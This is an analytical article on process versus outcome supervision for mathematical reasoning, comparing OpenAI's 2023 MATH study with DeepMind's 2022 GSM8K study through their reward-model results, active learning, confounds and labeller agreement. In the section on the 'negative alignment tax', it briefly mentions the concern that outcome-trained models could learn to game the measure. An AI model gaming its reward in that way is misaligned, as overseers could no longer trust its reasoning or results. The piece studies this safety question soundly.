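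The reason for this choice is that if a solution gets a high score but has the wrong answer, the PRM must have overrated at least one of its steps, and a human label can correct that. In the invented pencil problem, a solution that multiplied 4 by 6 and got 30 would teach the PRM little, because it would probably already get a low score. A solution that ignored the returned pencils might be more useful.

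The selection lowered the share of labelled solutions that ended in a correct answer from 85.1% in the first phase to 13.2% in the second. Most of the labelled steps were still correct (74.1% in the second phase), because a wrong solution usually contains several sound steps before its first mistake. But few of the solutions can have been false positives, which reach a correct answer through faulty steps, so the PRM learned to recognise bad steps mainly from solutions with wrong answers.

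### Training and scoring the two reward models

At the end of each step in a solution, the PRM predicts the probabilities that a person would label the step positive, neutral or negative. To score a whole solution, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step was positive, counting neutral as positive. The PRM scored all the steps of a solution in one pass, so this took no more passes than scoring the solution as a whole.

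To train the ORM, the researchers sampled 100 solutions to each problem at random, without selecting convincing ones, and had a program check the final answers. During training, the ORM predicts after every token whether the solution is correct, and the target is the same for every token in a solution. At test time, only the prediction at the last token is used.

The ORM's training set shared no solutions with the PRM's and was about ten times as large. The researchers did not train an ORM on the PRM's solutions alone, because nearly all of those had wrong answers. Adding them to randomly sampled solutions did not improve the ORM. The large-scale result therefore compares the best ORM and the best PRM the team could train, which differed in training data as well as label type.

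### The result on 500 held-out problems

The test set was MATH-500. The researchers had moved the rest of the MATH test set into the training set because they were collecting labels on many solutions to each problem and worried that the PRM would overfit if it were trained on only the 7,500 official training problems. The 500 problems resemble the full test set in their mix of subjects and difficulty levels.

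| Method | Problems solved | Out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| PRM, best-of-1860 | 78.2% | 391 |
| ORM, best-of-1860 | 72.4% | 362 |
| Majority voting | 69.6% | 348 |

Lightman gave the same figures for the ORM and majority voting in the talk, and put the previous record on MATH at 50.3%, set by Google's Minerva model. Majority voting alone accounts for about 19 of the 28 points between the old record and the new one, so most of the gain came from using a stronger policy and sampling it many times.

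The PRM beat the ORM by 29 problems. On a test of this size, each percentage has a standard error of about two points, but both reward models ranked the same solutions to the same problems, so the difference between them is more reliable than one between two separate samples. The ORM beat majority voting by only 14 problems, and much of that lead could be due to chance.

The PRM did better than the ORM at every value of N, and the gap grew as N rose. A reward model that overrates fewer wrong solutions gains more from a larger N. Lightman and colleagues also tried the weighted vote that Uesato and colleagues had mostly used, but it gave no noticeable improvement over choosing the solution the PRM scored highest.

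The choice of scoring rule, including whether neutral steps count as positive or negative, changed the PRM's result very little:

| | Product of step scores | Lowest step score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The four results span 0.8 points, or four problems. The headline figure is the highest of the four and comes from the test problems themselves, so it may very slightly overstate performance. The lowest result is still 5 points above the ORM's.

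Lightman said that letting the model use tools such as a calculator had not raised the result above 78%, and thought the PRM already provided much of the benefit of a calculator. On a hard trigonometry problem with a lot of algebra, 99 of 100 solutions might contain a slip, and the PRM was good at finding the one that didn't.

The absolute scores are now dated. A 1.5-billion-parameter baseline model in *ATTNPO* (2026), a paper on shortening models' reasoning, scored 82.1% on the same 500 problems.

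### Easy problems, hard problems and mistakes the PRM missed

Lightman and colleagues sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the policy solved them. The PRM beat the ORM in all five, so its overall lead does not come only from a few very hard problems.

On the easiest fifth of problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as N increased, much as the accuracy of Cobbe and colleagues' verifier had on GSM8K. The PRM's accuracy on the same solutions did not fall. Extra samples helped most on the hardest fifth, because the policy may need hundreds of attempts to produce one correct solution.

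The researchers printed some of these rare successes. The policy solved one trigonometry problem in about 0.1% of its attempts, or roughly two in 1,860, and the PRM ranked a correct solution first. Majority voting has almost no chance on such a problem. The policy solved another problem 5.8% of the time, and the printed solution works by guessing values and checking them. With this method, models often output a false claim that a guess works, but here the guess was right and the PRM scored the steps highly. The researchers chose these examples by hand, so they don't show how often the PRM succeeded in such cases.

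The paper also includes wrong solutions that the PRM scored highly. In one, Alice and Bob exchange balls of five colours, and the solution counts five ways for them to swap balls of the same colour. The correct number is ten, since Bob by then has two balls of that colour and could return either. Another solution claims that a sequence repeats every 12 terms when it repeats every 10. A third makes a mistake in long division and loses the leading zeros in a repeating decimal. Each of these steps looks plausible on its own, and finding the error requires redoing the count or the division. The policy solved these problems about 9% to 19% of the time, so they were far from the hardest in the set.

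### Recent exams

Many MATH problems appear on websites, often with solutions, so GPT-4's training data may have included some of them. Lightman and colleagues used a text-matching program to remove such problems from MathMix, but this method misses reworded problems. They saw no clear signs of memorised solutions. They also argued that any leak would raise all the methods' scores about equally and leave the comparison mostly intact.

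The researchers also tested the large reward models on American exams released after OpenAI assembled GPT-4's pretraining data. Three were Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which high-school students take for college credit. The others were the AMC10 and AMC12, from a series of contests that also supplied problems for MATH. The policy generated 100 solutions to each question.

| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority voting |
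|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC10 and AMC12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

(The researchers give the number of questions as 224 in their text, but the rows add up to 234, and the combined percentages fit the larger number better.)

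The PRM came first on every exam, including two outside mathematics, the subject it had trained on. It beat the ORM by 9.1 points overall, a larger lead than on MATH. Most of that lead came from the AP exams, where the PRM answered about 19 more of the 150 questions correctly. On the AMC, the exam closest to MATH, it answered only three or four more of the 84 questions correctly, too few to rule out chance.

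The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, answering 9 fewer questions correctly in total, and finished ahead overall only because of its AMC results. Part of the PRM's large lead over the ORM on the AP exams is therefore due to the ORM transferring poorly to them. The PRM answered about 10 more AP questions correctly than majority voting did.

### The small-scale experiment

The large PRM and ORM differed in more than the precision of their labels. They were trained on different solutions, and the PRM's were fewer, mostly wrong and specially selected. The ORM's training labels also marked solutions as correct when they reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Either difference might have affected the result.

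Separating these causes with human labellers would have meant paying for several new datasets. Lightman and colleagues instead used the finished large PRM as a substitute for the labellers and trained small reward models on its judgements. The experiment went as follows:

1. A small policy wrote solutions to the training problems. The researchers made datasets of different sizes, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem.
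2. They labelled every dataset in three ways: with step labels from the large PRM, with one label per solution from the large PRM, and with one label per solution from the final-answer check.
3. They trained a separate small reward model on each set of labels, and repeated the training with three random seeds.
4. Each reward model then chose the best of 500 new solutions to each test problem, and the program checked the answers.

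To turn the large PRM's probabilities into labels, the researchers counted a step as wrong if the PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative. They chose this low threshold because the PRM tended to underestimate that chance slightly. The step labels stopped at the first wrong step, as the human labels had. For the single label, they counted a solution as correct only if every step passed.

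Applied to the three invented solutions to the pencil problem, and supposing that the large PRM judges each step perfectly, the labels would be:

| Solution | Step labels | Single label from the large PRM | Final-answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trace, answer 15 | right, right, right | correct | correct |
| Wrong trace, answer 12 | right, right, wrong | incorrect | incorrect |
| False positive, answer 15 | right, wrong | incorrect | correct |

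Step labels gave the best reward models at every dataset size. Single labels from the large PRM came second and final-answer checks last. The researchers then took the reward models trained on 200 solutions per problem and varied the number of solutions they ranked. Single labels from the large PRM again did noticeably better than final-answer checks.

All three kinds of reward model were trained on the same solutions, so the selection of training data cannot explain these differences. The gap between the two kinds of single label arises largely because the large PRM can reject false positives that the final-answer check accepts. Step labels and single labels from the same PRM both reject false positives, but the step labels also show where a solution first goes wrong, which explains the gap between them.

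Lightman and colleagues argue that this information is valuable because it makes credit assignment easier, the task of working out which part of a long sequence caused the final result. A reward model that learns only that a 15-step solution is wrong has to use many other examples to infer which step was at fault. On hard problems almost every solution contains an error somewhere, so learning that one more is wrong adds very little. Lightman suggested that an ORM might close this part of the gap if it had far more data.

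The size of the benefit from process supervision depends on which of the two kinds of single label is used for the outcome-supervised baseline. The researchers preferred the large PRM's single labels because they thought MATH produces unusually many false positives, which would make final-answer checking look worse there than elsewhere. They also encouraged readers to draw their own conclusions.

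Using a PRM to label the solutions is the right choice for measuring how much it helps to know where an error is, since it isolates that factor. But those labels are not outcome supervision in the usual sense, because they depend on a judgement of every step. A developer who wants to avoid judging steps can only use the final-answer check, and for that developer the relevant gap is the full one between the best and worst reward models. Using a PRM as the labeller also introduces confounds, which bear on why the study's result differs from DeepMind's.

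### What active learning contributed

The researchers could not afford to collect the human labels again without active learning, so they measured the effect of active learning in the small-scale setting too. They trained a small reward model, the selector, on one solution per problem, then used it to score 1,000 further solutions to each problem. They built training sets from these solutions: 80% of each set were the highest-scoring solutions with wrong answers, and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest, right or wrong. The large PRM labelled the steps in the selected solutions.

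Lightman and colleagues compared the trend lines with and without selection and estimated that someone labelling random solutions would need about 2.6 times as many as with active learning to get an equally good reward model. Active learning therefore greatly reduces the work in a project that needs hundreds of thousands of human labels, though the difference in accuracy is modest. Lightman called the actively trained reward model "a little bit better, but not a lot better" than one trained on random solutions.

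Training on the largest set, with 200 solutions per problem, gave slightly worse results than the trend predicted. The researchers' best explanation is that 200 is a fifth of the 1,000 solutions available for each problem, so they could not be very selective and the set lacked variety.

They also tried retraining the selector as new labels came in. The process was unstable for reasons they could not find, and the resulting reward models were no better than those from a selector trained once. They still expected some version of retraining to help, but said they had no concrete evidence for it. Yet they had retrained the large PRM after every round of human labelling. The small-scale experiment therefore supports their decision to show labellers convincing wrong answers, but not the repeated retraining.

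Later work has further reduced the number of labels needed by choosing steps differently. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) trains several PRM predictors together and requests labels only for steps where their predictions are uncertain. The resulting model scored 75.0% on ProcessBench, the test of finding the first wrong step, with at most a fifth of the labelling budget of earlier methods.

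### The "negative alignment tax"

Safety researchers use the term alignment tax for what developers give up to make an AI system behave as people intend. If a safer method makes a system less capable, developers under commercial pressure may not use it. Lightman and colleagues claimed that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, since it was both safer and more accurate in their experiments.

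OpenAI's researchers based their case for the accuracy of process supervision on the results above, but they argued for its safety without measuring it. Process supervision rewards reasoning that people have approved, so they expected it to produce reasoning that people can follow. They also shared Ought's worry that a model trained on outcomes could learn to game the measure.

A reader commenting on *improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, a LessWrong post that quotes OpenAI's 2023 announcement of the same name, objected that the experiments concern capabilities and bear on safety only by analogy. The study's design supports the objection. The announcement describes process supervision as directly training a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. That would happen if developers used a PRM to train a policy, but the researchers did not do this. They also did not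 measure whether the solutions the PRM chose contained sounder reasoning than those the ORM chose.

Lightman said in the talk that it was still an open question how to use the labels to train better policies. A model built from GPT-4 could learn to point out wrong steps that GPT-4 itself had written, which suggests that the base model made these mistakes despite having some of the knowledge needed to avoid them.

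The claim also covers only one kind of alignment tax. In the essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, one of the study's co-authors, lists three: lower performance, the expense of development, and delay before release. The experiments address only performance. Paying for human feedback is a development expense, and process supervision costs much more than outcome supervision when a program can check the answers.

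In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated that replacing an outcome-trained verifier with a process-trained one improved performance on a mathematics benchmark as much as training the underlying model with about eight times the computation. They put the computing cost of the change at about 0.001% of the cost of the original training. Their cost figures exclude human labour, the main expense of step labels, and they did not have high confidence in any single estimate of this kind.

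Commenting on *the case for a negative alignment tax*, a later LessWrong post, one reader argued that process supervision should be compared with the best other use of the same money. By that standard, it would still carry a positive alignment tax if a laboratory could gain more accuracy by spending its labelling budget elsewhere. Lightman and colleagues did not test this. The post also presents OpenAI's o1 models as the strongest evidence so far that rewarding each step improves both capability and safety. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied in its public documents on o1 that it used process supervision.

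OpenAI limited its claim to mathematics and said in both the announcement and the study that it is unknown how broadly the results will hold elsewhere. Lightman said most of the work had stayed in mathematics because an answer key makes a model easy to test, and reasoning in philosophy or creative writing has no answer key. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which presents a collection of solutions with annotated errors, still treats the question as open. Steps in mathematics are usually clear and errors relatively unambiguous, so it is uncertain whether a model trained on such steps can find errors in medicine, law or biology.

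## Why the two studies disagree

In DeepMind's 2022 comparison on grade-school problems, process and outcome supervision produced similar numbers of correct answers. In OpenAI's 2023 comparison on competition problems, process supervision produced clearly more. The headline findings differ partly because DeepMind's is about policies and OpenAI's is about reward models. But even when only the reward models are compared, step labels helped far more in OpenAI's study. The most likely causes are DeepMind's very small set of step labels, a training method that probably kept its PRM close to its ORM, and a selection rule that narrows the gap between reward models. OpenAI's harder problems may also have contributed, but the evidence for that is weaker.

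### The designs side by side

| | DeepMind, 2022 | OpenAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70 billion parameters | GPT-4, plus smaller models for the small-scale part |
| Problems | GSM8K (grade school) | MATH (high-school competitions) |
| Target of supervision | Policy and reward model | Reward model only |
| Solutions with human step labels | 1,560, to 530 problems | About 75,000, to 12,000 problems |
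| Choice of solutions to label | Three per problem, from problems that the majority vote got wrong | Mostly high-scoring solutions with wrong answers |
| Help given to labellers | Reference solution | Correct final answer only |
| Training data for the ORM | 96 solutions per problem | 100 solutions per problem |
| Starting point of the PRM | The finished ORM | GPT-4 after extra training on mathematics |
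| Selection rule | Weighted vote among 96 solutions | Highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions |
| Trace error | Measured | Not measured |

In DeepMind's best-known result, a policy trained on final answers had a final-answer error rate of 23.5%, and one trained to imitate human solutions had a rate of 22.3%. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) points out that this result concerns training the policy rather than an external verifier. OpenAI did no reinforcement learning, so it has no comparable figure.

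Both studies compared a PRM and an ORM at choosing among the same policy's solutions. Using the PRM instead of the ORM lowered the final-answer error from 14.8% to 14.1% at DeepMind, and from 27.6% to 21.8% at OpenAI. DeepMind's PRM removed about 5% of the ORM's errors and OpenAI's removed about 21%, so the smaller room for improvement on GSM8K does not account for the difference. Chance may account for part of it, since the PRM's lead at DeepMind was nine problems in 1,319, which is compatible with a true lead of zero or of about two percentage points.

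### The amount of supervision

Lightman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the scale of supervision. In their small-scale experiment, step labels gave better reward models than outcome labels at every dataset size. But a small dataset with step labels did about as well as a large one with outcome labels, and they argue that DeepMind made this kind of comparison.

The label counts fit this explanation. DeepMind had more than 400 outcome-labeled solutions for every step-labeled one, while OpenAI had about 16, if its ORM drew on all 12,000 training problems.

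This explanation needs some correction, however. The smallest dataset in OpenAI's small-scale experiment had one solution per problem, or about 12,000 in all. That is about eight times as many as DeepMind labelled, so DeepMind's dataset was smaller than any in that experiment. DeepMind's PRM also started from the finished ORM, so 1,560 step-labelled solutions on top of 680,000 outcome-labelled ones would be expected to add only a little.

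The training method may have made the addition even smaller. Uesato and colleagues trained the PRM with a learning rate of 10<sup>−7</sup>, a twentieth of the rate they used for imitating human solutions. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes a model, so the PRM probably stayed close to the ORM.

Step labels can help even with fairly little data if the ORM learns from no more solutions than the PRM. In *MATH-SHEPHERD*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained PRMs on step labels computed automatically, by finishing a solution several times from each step and checking the answers. With 10,000 training examples, their PRM was about four points more accurate than their ORM. This suggests that the imbalance between DeepMind's two datasets mattered more than the small size of the PRM's dataset.

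OpenAI's explanation does not apply to DeepMind's policies. The policy that imitated human solutions had a written solution to every training problem, so process supervision was not scarce for it.

### How much a label tells

For the same number of solutions, labels that locate the first error can provide more information than labels that only mark each solution right or wrong. In a 10-step solution, the first error can be at any of the 10 steps, or there may be none. A label that locates it therefore has 11 possible values and carries at most log<sub>2</sub> 11, or about 3.5 bits, compared with at most 1 bit for a right-or-wrong label.

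A label reaches the maximum only when all its values are equally likely. Suppose instead that a solution with *n* steps is wrong with probability *q*, and that the first error is equally likely to be at any step. The step labels then carry

H<sub>b</sub>(*q*) + *q* log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits,

where H<sub>b</sub>(*q*) is the information in a single right-or-wrong label. For 10 steps this gives:

| Share of solutions that are wrong | Single label | Location of first error | Ratio |
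|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 bits | 0.45 bits | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.00 bit | 2.66 bits | 2.7 |
| 95% | 0.29 bits | 3.44 bits | 12 |

Step labels have the greatest advantage on hard problems, where nearly every solution is wrong and a single label for the whole solution provides almost no information. This is OpenAI's credit-assignment argument, and it gives a reason to expect the gap between process and outcome supervision to depend on problem difficulty.

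By the same arithmetic, DeepMind's datasets were very unequal. Its solutions averaged about six steps, so its step labels carried at most about 4,500 bits in total. Its outcome labels carried up to 680,000 bits, a limit about 150 times as high. OpenAI's step labels carried up to roughly 270,000 bits and its outcome labels up to 1.2 million, a limit four to five times as high. These are all upper limits, and many labels repeat information found in others.

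More information per label does not guarantee a better model. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that reinforcement learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than from process supervision, under standard assumptions about how well the training data cover the possible solutions.

### Which method needed "less data"

The two papers disagree about which method needed less data at DeepMind. Lightman and colleagues write that process supervision achieved its results there "with less data", but Uesato and colleagues write in their abstract that outcome supervision needed "less label supervision".

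Both statements can be true, because they are probably based on different counts. Uesato and colleagues count the text that people have to supply. For 7,118 training problems, final answers take at most about 28,000 tokens, compared with more than a million for written solutions.

Lightman and colleagues do not define "data", but they may be counting solutions. The policy trained by imitation learned from 7,118 human solutions, while final-answer RL generated about 680,000 solutions in each round. They may instead mean the reward models, since people labelled 1,560 solutions for the PRM and a program labelled about 680,000 for the ORM. Their statement would then be only partly right, because DeepMind's PRM started from the ORM and so also drew on its data. Process supervision did not take less human work on either reading.

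### Harder problems

Wang, Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on difficulty, because they applied one method to both GSM8K and MATH-500. The table gives the PRM's lead over the ORM in percentage points, calculated from the accuracies they report. Each policy generated 256 solutions per problem.

| Policy | GSM8K, highest score | GSM8K, weighted vote | MATH-500, highest score | MATH-500, weighted vote |
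|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 1.4 | 0.4 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| LLemma-34B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Wang, Li and colleagues note that, for the three bigger policies, process supervision's lead over the ORM was larger on MATH-500 than on GSM8K. They suggest that an ORM works well on GSM8K because its problems need fewer steps. But for these policies they built the GSM8K reward models from LLaMA2-70B and the MATH reward models from LLemma-34B, so the base models differed as well as the problems. For Mistral-7B they used the same base model on both datasets, and the lead when choosing the highest-scoring solution was 0.9 points on each.

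The pattern also depends on how improvement is measured. As a share of the ORM's errors, the PRM's improvement was larger on GSM8K than on MATH-500 for all four policies. With LLaMA2-70B, for example, the PRM removed 17% of the errors on GSM8K and 7% on MATH-500. This measure somewhat understates the improvement on MATH-500, the harder dataset, because some of its problems probably have no correct solution among the 256 for a reward model to select.

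Difficulty also depends on the policy. MATH is much harder than GSM8K, but GPT-4 was also a much stronger model than DeepMind's, so the problems were fairly similar in difficulty for the two systems. A majority vote missed 22.3% of GSM8K problems with DeepMind's imitating policy and 30.4% of MATH problems with OpenAI's policy. Within MATH, OpenAI's PRM beat the ORM even on the fifth of problems that were easiest for the policy.

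*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports a large gap on GSM8K itself, though it tested reinforcement learning rather than selection. A small model reached 63.7% with step rewards alone and 53.8% with final-answer rewards alone. It had solved only 33.1% of the problems before training, so GSM8K was hard for that model.

Process supervision does not always have a large lead, even with hard problems and human step labels. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models with 7 and 34 billion parameters on OpenAI's published labels and tested them on MATH-500. The PRMs and ORMs performed similarly, with the PRMs slightly ahead on the harder problems.

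The experiment behind that result differed from OpenAI's in several ways. Sun and colleagues trained only on the three easier levels of MATH, and their policy was far weaker than GPT-4. Their reward models also had to rank another model's solutions, whereas OpenAI's labellers had judged GPT-4's. Wang, Li and colleagues suspected that a similar mismatch hurt the PRM they trained on OpenAI's labels. DeepMind and OpenAI each labelled solutions from the policy they tested, so such a mismatch cannot explain why their results differ.

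### False positives in the ORM's training labels

False positives probably harmed the ORM somewhat on MATH. In OpenAI's small-scale experiment, reward models trained on whole-solution labels that could exclude false positives did better than those trained on final-answer checks.

False positives, solutions that reach the correct answer through wrong steps, could explain the disagreement only if they did more harm on MATH than on GSM8K, and neither study measured that. Lightman and colleagues believed that MATH gives false positives too much prominence. Uesato and colleagues thought that wrong steps rarely lead to correct answers in mathematics, but on GSM8K they found errors in 11.4% of the correct-answer solutions that majority voting selected from their imitating policy. Lightman and colleagues did not measure trace error, so there is no corresponding figure for MATH.

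OpenAI's scoring also limits how much false positives can affect the results. An ORM that selects a false positive still gets credit for a correct answer, so its score falls only if training on false positives leads it to choose solutions with wrong answers.

### ORMs that learn to judge steps

DeepMind's ORM agreed with human step labels more often than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. If an ORM already judges steps well on GSM8K, human step labels can add little. This would explain the disagreement if ORMs failed to learn to judge steps well on MATH.

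ORMs may do worse on harder problems. Policies fail more often on these problems, and Havrilla and colleagues found that ORMs often score sound steps too low when the policy that generated their training data usually fails.

Sun and colleagues tested the explanation on two training sets derived from MATH. The ORM's predictions again agreed more with the PRM's predictions than with the final-answer labels, so the effect is not confined to easy problems. But the imitation was poor. On a balanced set of steps with human labels, where guessing would score 50%, the ORM classified 64.3% correctly and the PRM 80.4%. (Their table labels both rows as ORMs, evidently a slip.)

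The PRM's better judgement of steps did not make it much better at selecting answers. The ORM was more accurate at judging whether a whole solution had the right final answer, by 71.7% to 63.5%. A reward model trained on both kinds of label scored 79.8% on steps and 74.4% on final answers, and selected solutions better than either the PRM or the ORM. Even if ORMs judge steps badly on MATH, that alone does not explain OpenAI's result.

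### The selection rule

DeepMind used a weighted vote, adding up the scores of the solutions that reached each final answer, while OpenAI took the single highest-scoring solution. A weighted vote depends partly on how many solutions reach each answer. That number is the same for both reward models, so the vote should make their results more alike.

The results from Wang, Li and colleagues support this. In all eight comparisons in the table above, the PRM's lead was smaller with the weighted vote. On GSM8K with the three larger policies, it fell from 0.7–1.4 points to 0.1–0.4 points. The PRM's small lead in DeepMind's study, which also used a weighted vote on GSM8K, seems typical compared with these results.

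OpenAI's selection rule may have favoured its PRM. Lightman and colleagues report that weighted voting did not noticeably improve the PRM's results, but they do not report its effect on the ORM. In Wang, Li and colleagues' experiments, weighted voting raised the ORM's accuracy on MATH-500 by 1.6 or 1.7 points for the three larger policies. A similar gain at OpenAI would have closed more than a quarter of the gap between its ORM and PRM.

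The rule for combining a PRM's step scores into one score can also determine whether the PRM or the ORM does better. *SPARE* (2025) reports that PRMs sometimes did worse than ORMs when the rule took the lowest step score or the product of all step scores, and did best when it took the last step's score. Sun and colleagues found that using the last step's score worked poorly for PRMs trained on human labels, but much better for PRMs trained on automatic ones. OpenAI's PRM beat its ORM by at least five points under all four rules OpenAI tried, so its result does not depend on this choice.

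The number of solutions matters too. OpenAI's gap widened as the reward models ranked more solutions, and *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024) reports the same trend for a PRM and an ORM built from one base model. DeepMind used 96 solutions per problem and OpenAI used 1,860. But OpenAI's PRM led by 9.1 points on recent exams with only 100 solutions per question, so a clear lead does not require a large number.

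### Confounds within each study

OpenAI designed its small-scale experiment to remove the differences between its large reward models, but the experiment has its own confounds. The step labels and one of the two sets of outcome labels came from the large PRM, which was trained on human step labels, so that set of outcome labels also depended on process supervision.

Converting probabilities to labels also affects the two kinds of label differently. The researchers call their 20% threshold for counting a step as wrong arbitrary, and they report no results for other values. If the large PRM wrongly flagged 2% of sound steps at this threshold, a sound 10-step solution would have an 18% chance of containing a false flag. That flag would make a single label for the whole solution wrong, while step labels would still be correct up to the flag. Some of the measured benefit of locating errors may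 therefore come from the greater noise in the single labels.

Another problem is that the experiment compares equal numbers of solutions, which is fair on cost only when no answer key exists and a person must read each solution to judge it. On MATH, a program can check final answers almost for free, so the same budget would buy far more outcome labels than process labels. OpenAI's large-scale comparison partly addresses this, because the ORM was trained on more than ten times as many solutions as the PRM and still performed worse. It does not show how the ORM would do with 100 or 1,000 times as many.

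DeepMind's main comparison changed several things at once. One policy imitated solutions written by people, while the outcome-trained policy learned from its own solutions. Human solutions may teach a policy new methods as well as sound reasoning, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of feedback on steps.

Uesato and colleagues also chose the best of five rounds of reinforcement learning by their error on the test problems. Even if all five rounds were equally good, choosing the one with the lowest error would lower the reported error by up to about one point through chance. This favoured the outcome-trained policy over the imitating policy, which had no rounds to choose from. The reported gap between the two policies was only 1.2 points. This selection did not affect the comparison of PRM and ORM on the imitating policy's solutions.

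### An experiment that would separate the factors

A cleaner experiment would randomly sample one fixed policy's solutions to problems that it solves rarely, about half the time, and nearly always. People would mark the first error in each solution or confirm that it had none. Researchers could then label the same solutions in three ways, without a teacher model or threshold: by the location of the first error, by a human verdict on the whole solution, and by an automatic check of the final answer. Reward models trained on error locations and on human verdicts would differ only in whether their labels included where the first error was. Those trained on human verdicts and on automatic checks would differ only in how their labels treated false positives.

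The researchers would train all these reward models from the same base model, on datasets ranging from DeepMind's 1,560 solutions to OpenAI's 75,000, and repeat each run with several random seeds. To compare the methods at equal cost, they would train an extra ORM on as many automatically labelled solutions as they could buy for the price of the human labels. They would also train an extra PRM, starting from a finished ORM, to test DeepMind's procedure. Each reward model would rank the same test solutions both by highest score and by weighted vote, using a scoring rule chosen beforehand on other problems. Raters would measure trace error without knowing which system had selected each solution.

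A separate experiment on policies is needed to distinguish the effect of imitating people from the effect of grading steps. It would train four policies, two starting from human solutions and two from a few-shot prompt. In each pair, one policy would receive step rewards and the other final-answer rewards. All four would use the same reinforcement learning algorithm and the same search for good solutions.

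OpenAI's published labels cannot replace the new human judgements. They can be converted into verdicts on whole solutions for free, but only 14.2% of the labelled solutions end in a correct answer, so they include few sound solutions and very few false positives. The test sets would also have to be larger. If exactly one of the two reward models succeeds on 8% of problems, detecting a true lead of one percentage point with 80% probability takes about 6,000 problems, more than three times as many as the GSM8K test set and MATH-500 combined.

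## How reliable and how costly human step labels are

DeepMind and OpenAI each trained a PRM on human judgements of steps, and DeepMind also used such judgements to measure trace error. People agree well on where a wrong solution makes its first mistake, but much less on whether a solution with a correct answer is sound, which is the judgement that trace error depends on.

### What labellers had to decide

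DeepMind's labellers had the GSM8K reference solution and marked the first major mistake in a solution, if they found one. OpenAI's labellers had only the correct final answer to check against, and rated each step positive, neutral or negative up to the first negative one.

DeepMind and OpenAI gave their labellers different standards for a good step. Suppose a step gives the correct value of a difficult sum but shows no working. Under DeepMind's instructions, the step would pass because it states nothing false. OpenAI's labellers should mark it negative, because they were told to accept only computations that a reader can easily verify.

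Lightman and colleagues also define the neutral label inconsistently. In their main text it indicates doubt about a step, but in their appendix it means the step is sound and makes no progress. Their main result was nearly the same whether neutral steps counted as positive or negative, so the inconsistency matters little for that result.

A reference solution helps labellers who could not solve the problem themselves, but it may lead them to reject other valid routes. In the pencil problem, for example, a labeller might reject the valid route that starts with the net number of pencils sold. Uesato and colleagues initially asked labellers to correct the mistakes they found, but some corrections stayed too close to the reference solution even though the model's earlier steps followed a different, valid approach. The researchers dropped the task, partly because they could not easily measure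 agreement on free-text corrections.

Knowing the final answer creates another bias, which affects both datasets because a reference solution also contains the answer. Labellers who see a wrong answer know there is a mistake to find, but when the answer is right they have less reason to read closely and may miss a false positive. Neither team compared labels made with and without this information, so the size of these biases is unknown.

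### DeepMind's quality checks

Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidates before using their labels. Each candidate judged four solutions in which three of the researchers had unanimously agreed on the first major mistake, and had to get at least three right. Of the 91, 21 passed. A four-question test screens candidates only roughly, since someone who is right 60% of the time passes it almost half the time. The test also used only clear cases.

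The researchers had two people label each problem in 20% of the training set, which let them compare labellers. They removed the four people who agreed with others less than 75% of the time, along with their labels, which made up 21% of the labelled training data. Inspection showed that these four were usually the ones at fault when labels disagreed. The remaining labellers agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time. The researchers note that this figure is slightly too high because they used the same problems to remove labellers and to measure agreement.

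To measure trace error, raters judged whether whole traces with correct answers were sound. They agreed 87% of the time, slightly less often than on the training labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was much lower for these judgements (0.34) than for the training labels (0.915).

### Why 87% agreement can be weak

Cohen's kappa is

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>),

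where p<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which two raters agree and p<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance if each gave out verdicts at random at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

With p<sub>o</sub> = 0.87 and κ = 0.34, chance agreement must be (0.87 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 80%. It is so high because most traces with correct answers look sound. If both raters call 89% of traces correct, they will both say "correct" by chance 79% of the time (0.89²) and both say "incorrect" 1% of the time (0.11²). Out of 200 traces, the published figures then imply roughly these counts:

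| | Second rater: sound | Second rater: faulty |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: sound | 165 | 13 |
| First rater: faulty | 13 | 9 |

The two raters each find a fault in 22 traces, but only nine of those traces, about 41% of each rater's total, are flagged by both.

Two people guessing would pick the same step only a few per cent of the time, so chance accounts for little of the 92% agreement on the training labels. Uesato and colleagues explain that mistakes are often fairly clear-cut in solutions with a wrong answer but can be more subtle when the answer is correct.

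The low kappa weakens the trace-error comparison more than it weakens any other result in the study. Final-answer error is measured without raters, and the PRM learned from the more reliable training labels. The finding that the ORM's predictions matched human step labels better than they matched final-answer labels is also more reliable, because the researchers had each of the 162 solutions behind it labelled more than once and settled the disagreements themselves.

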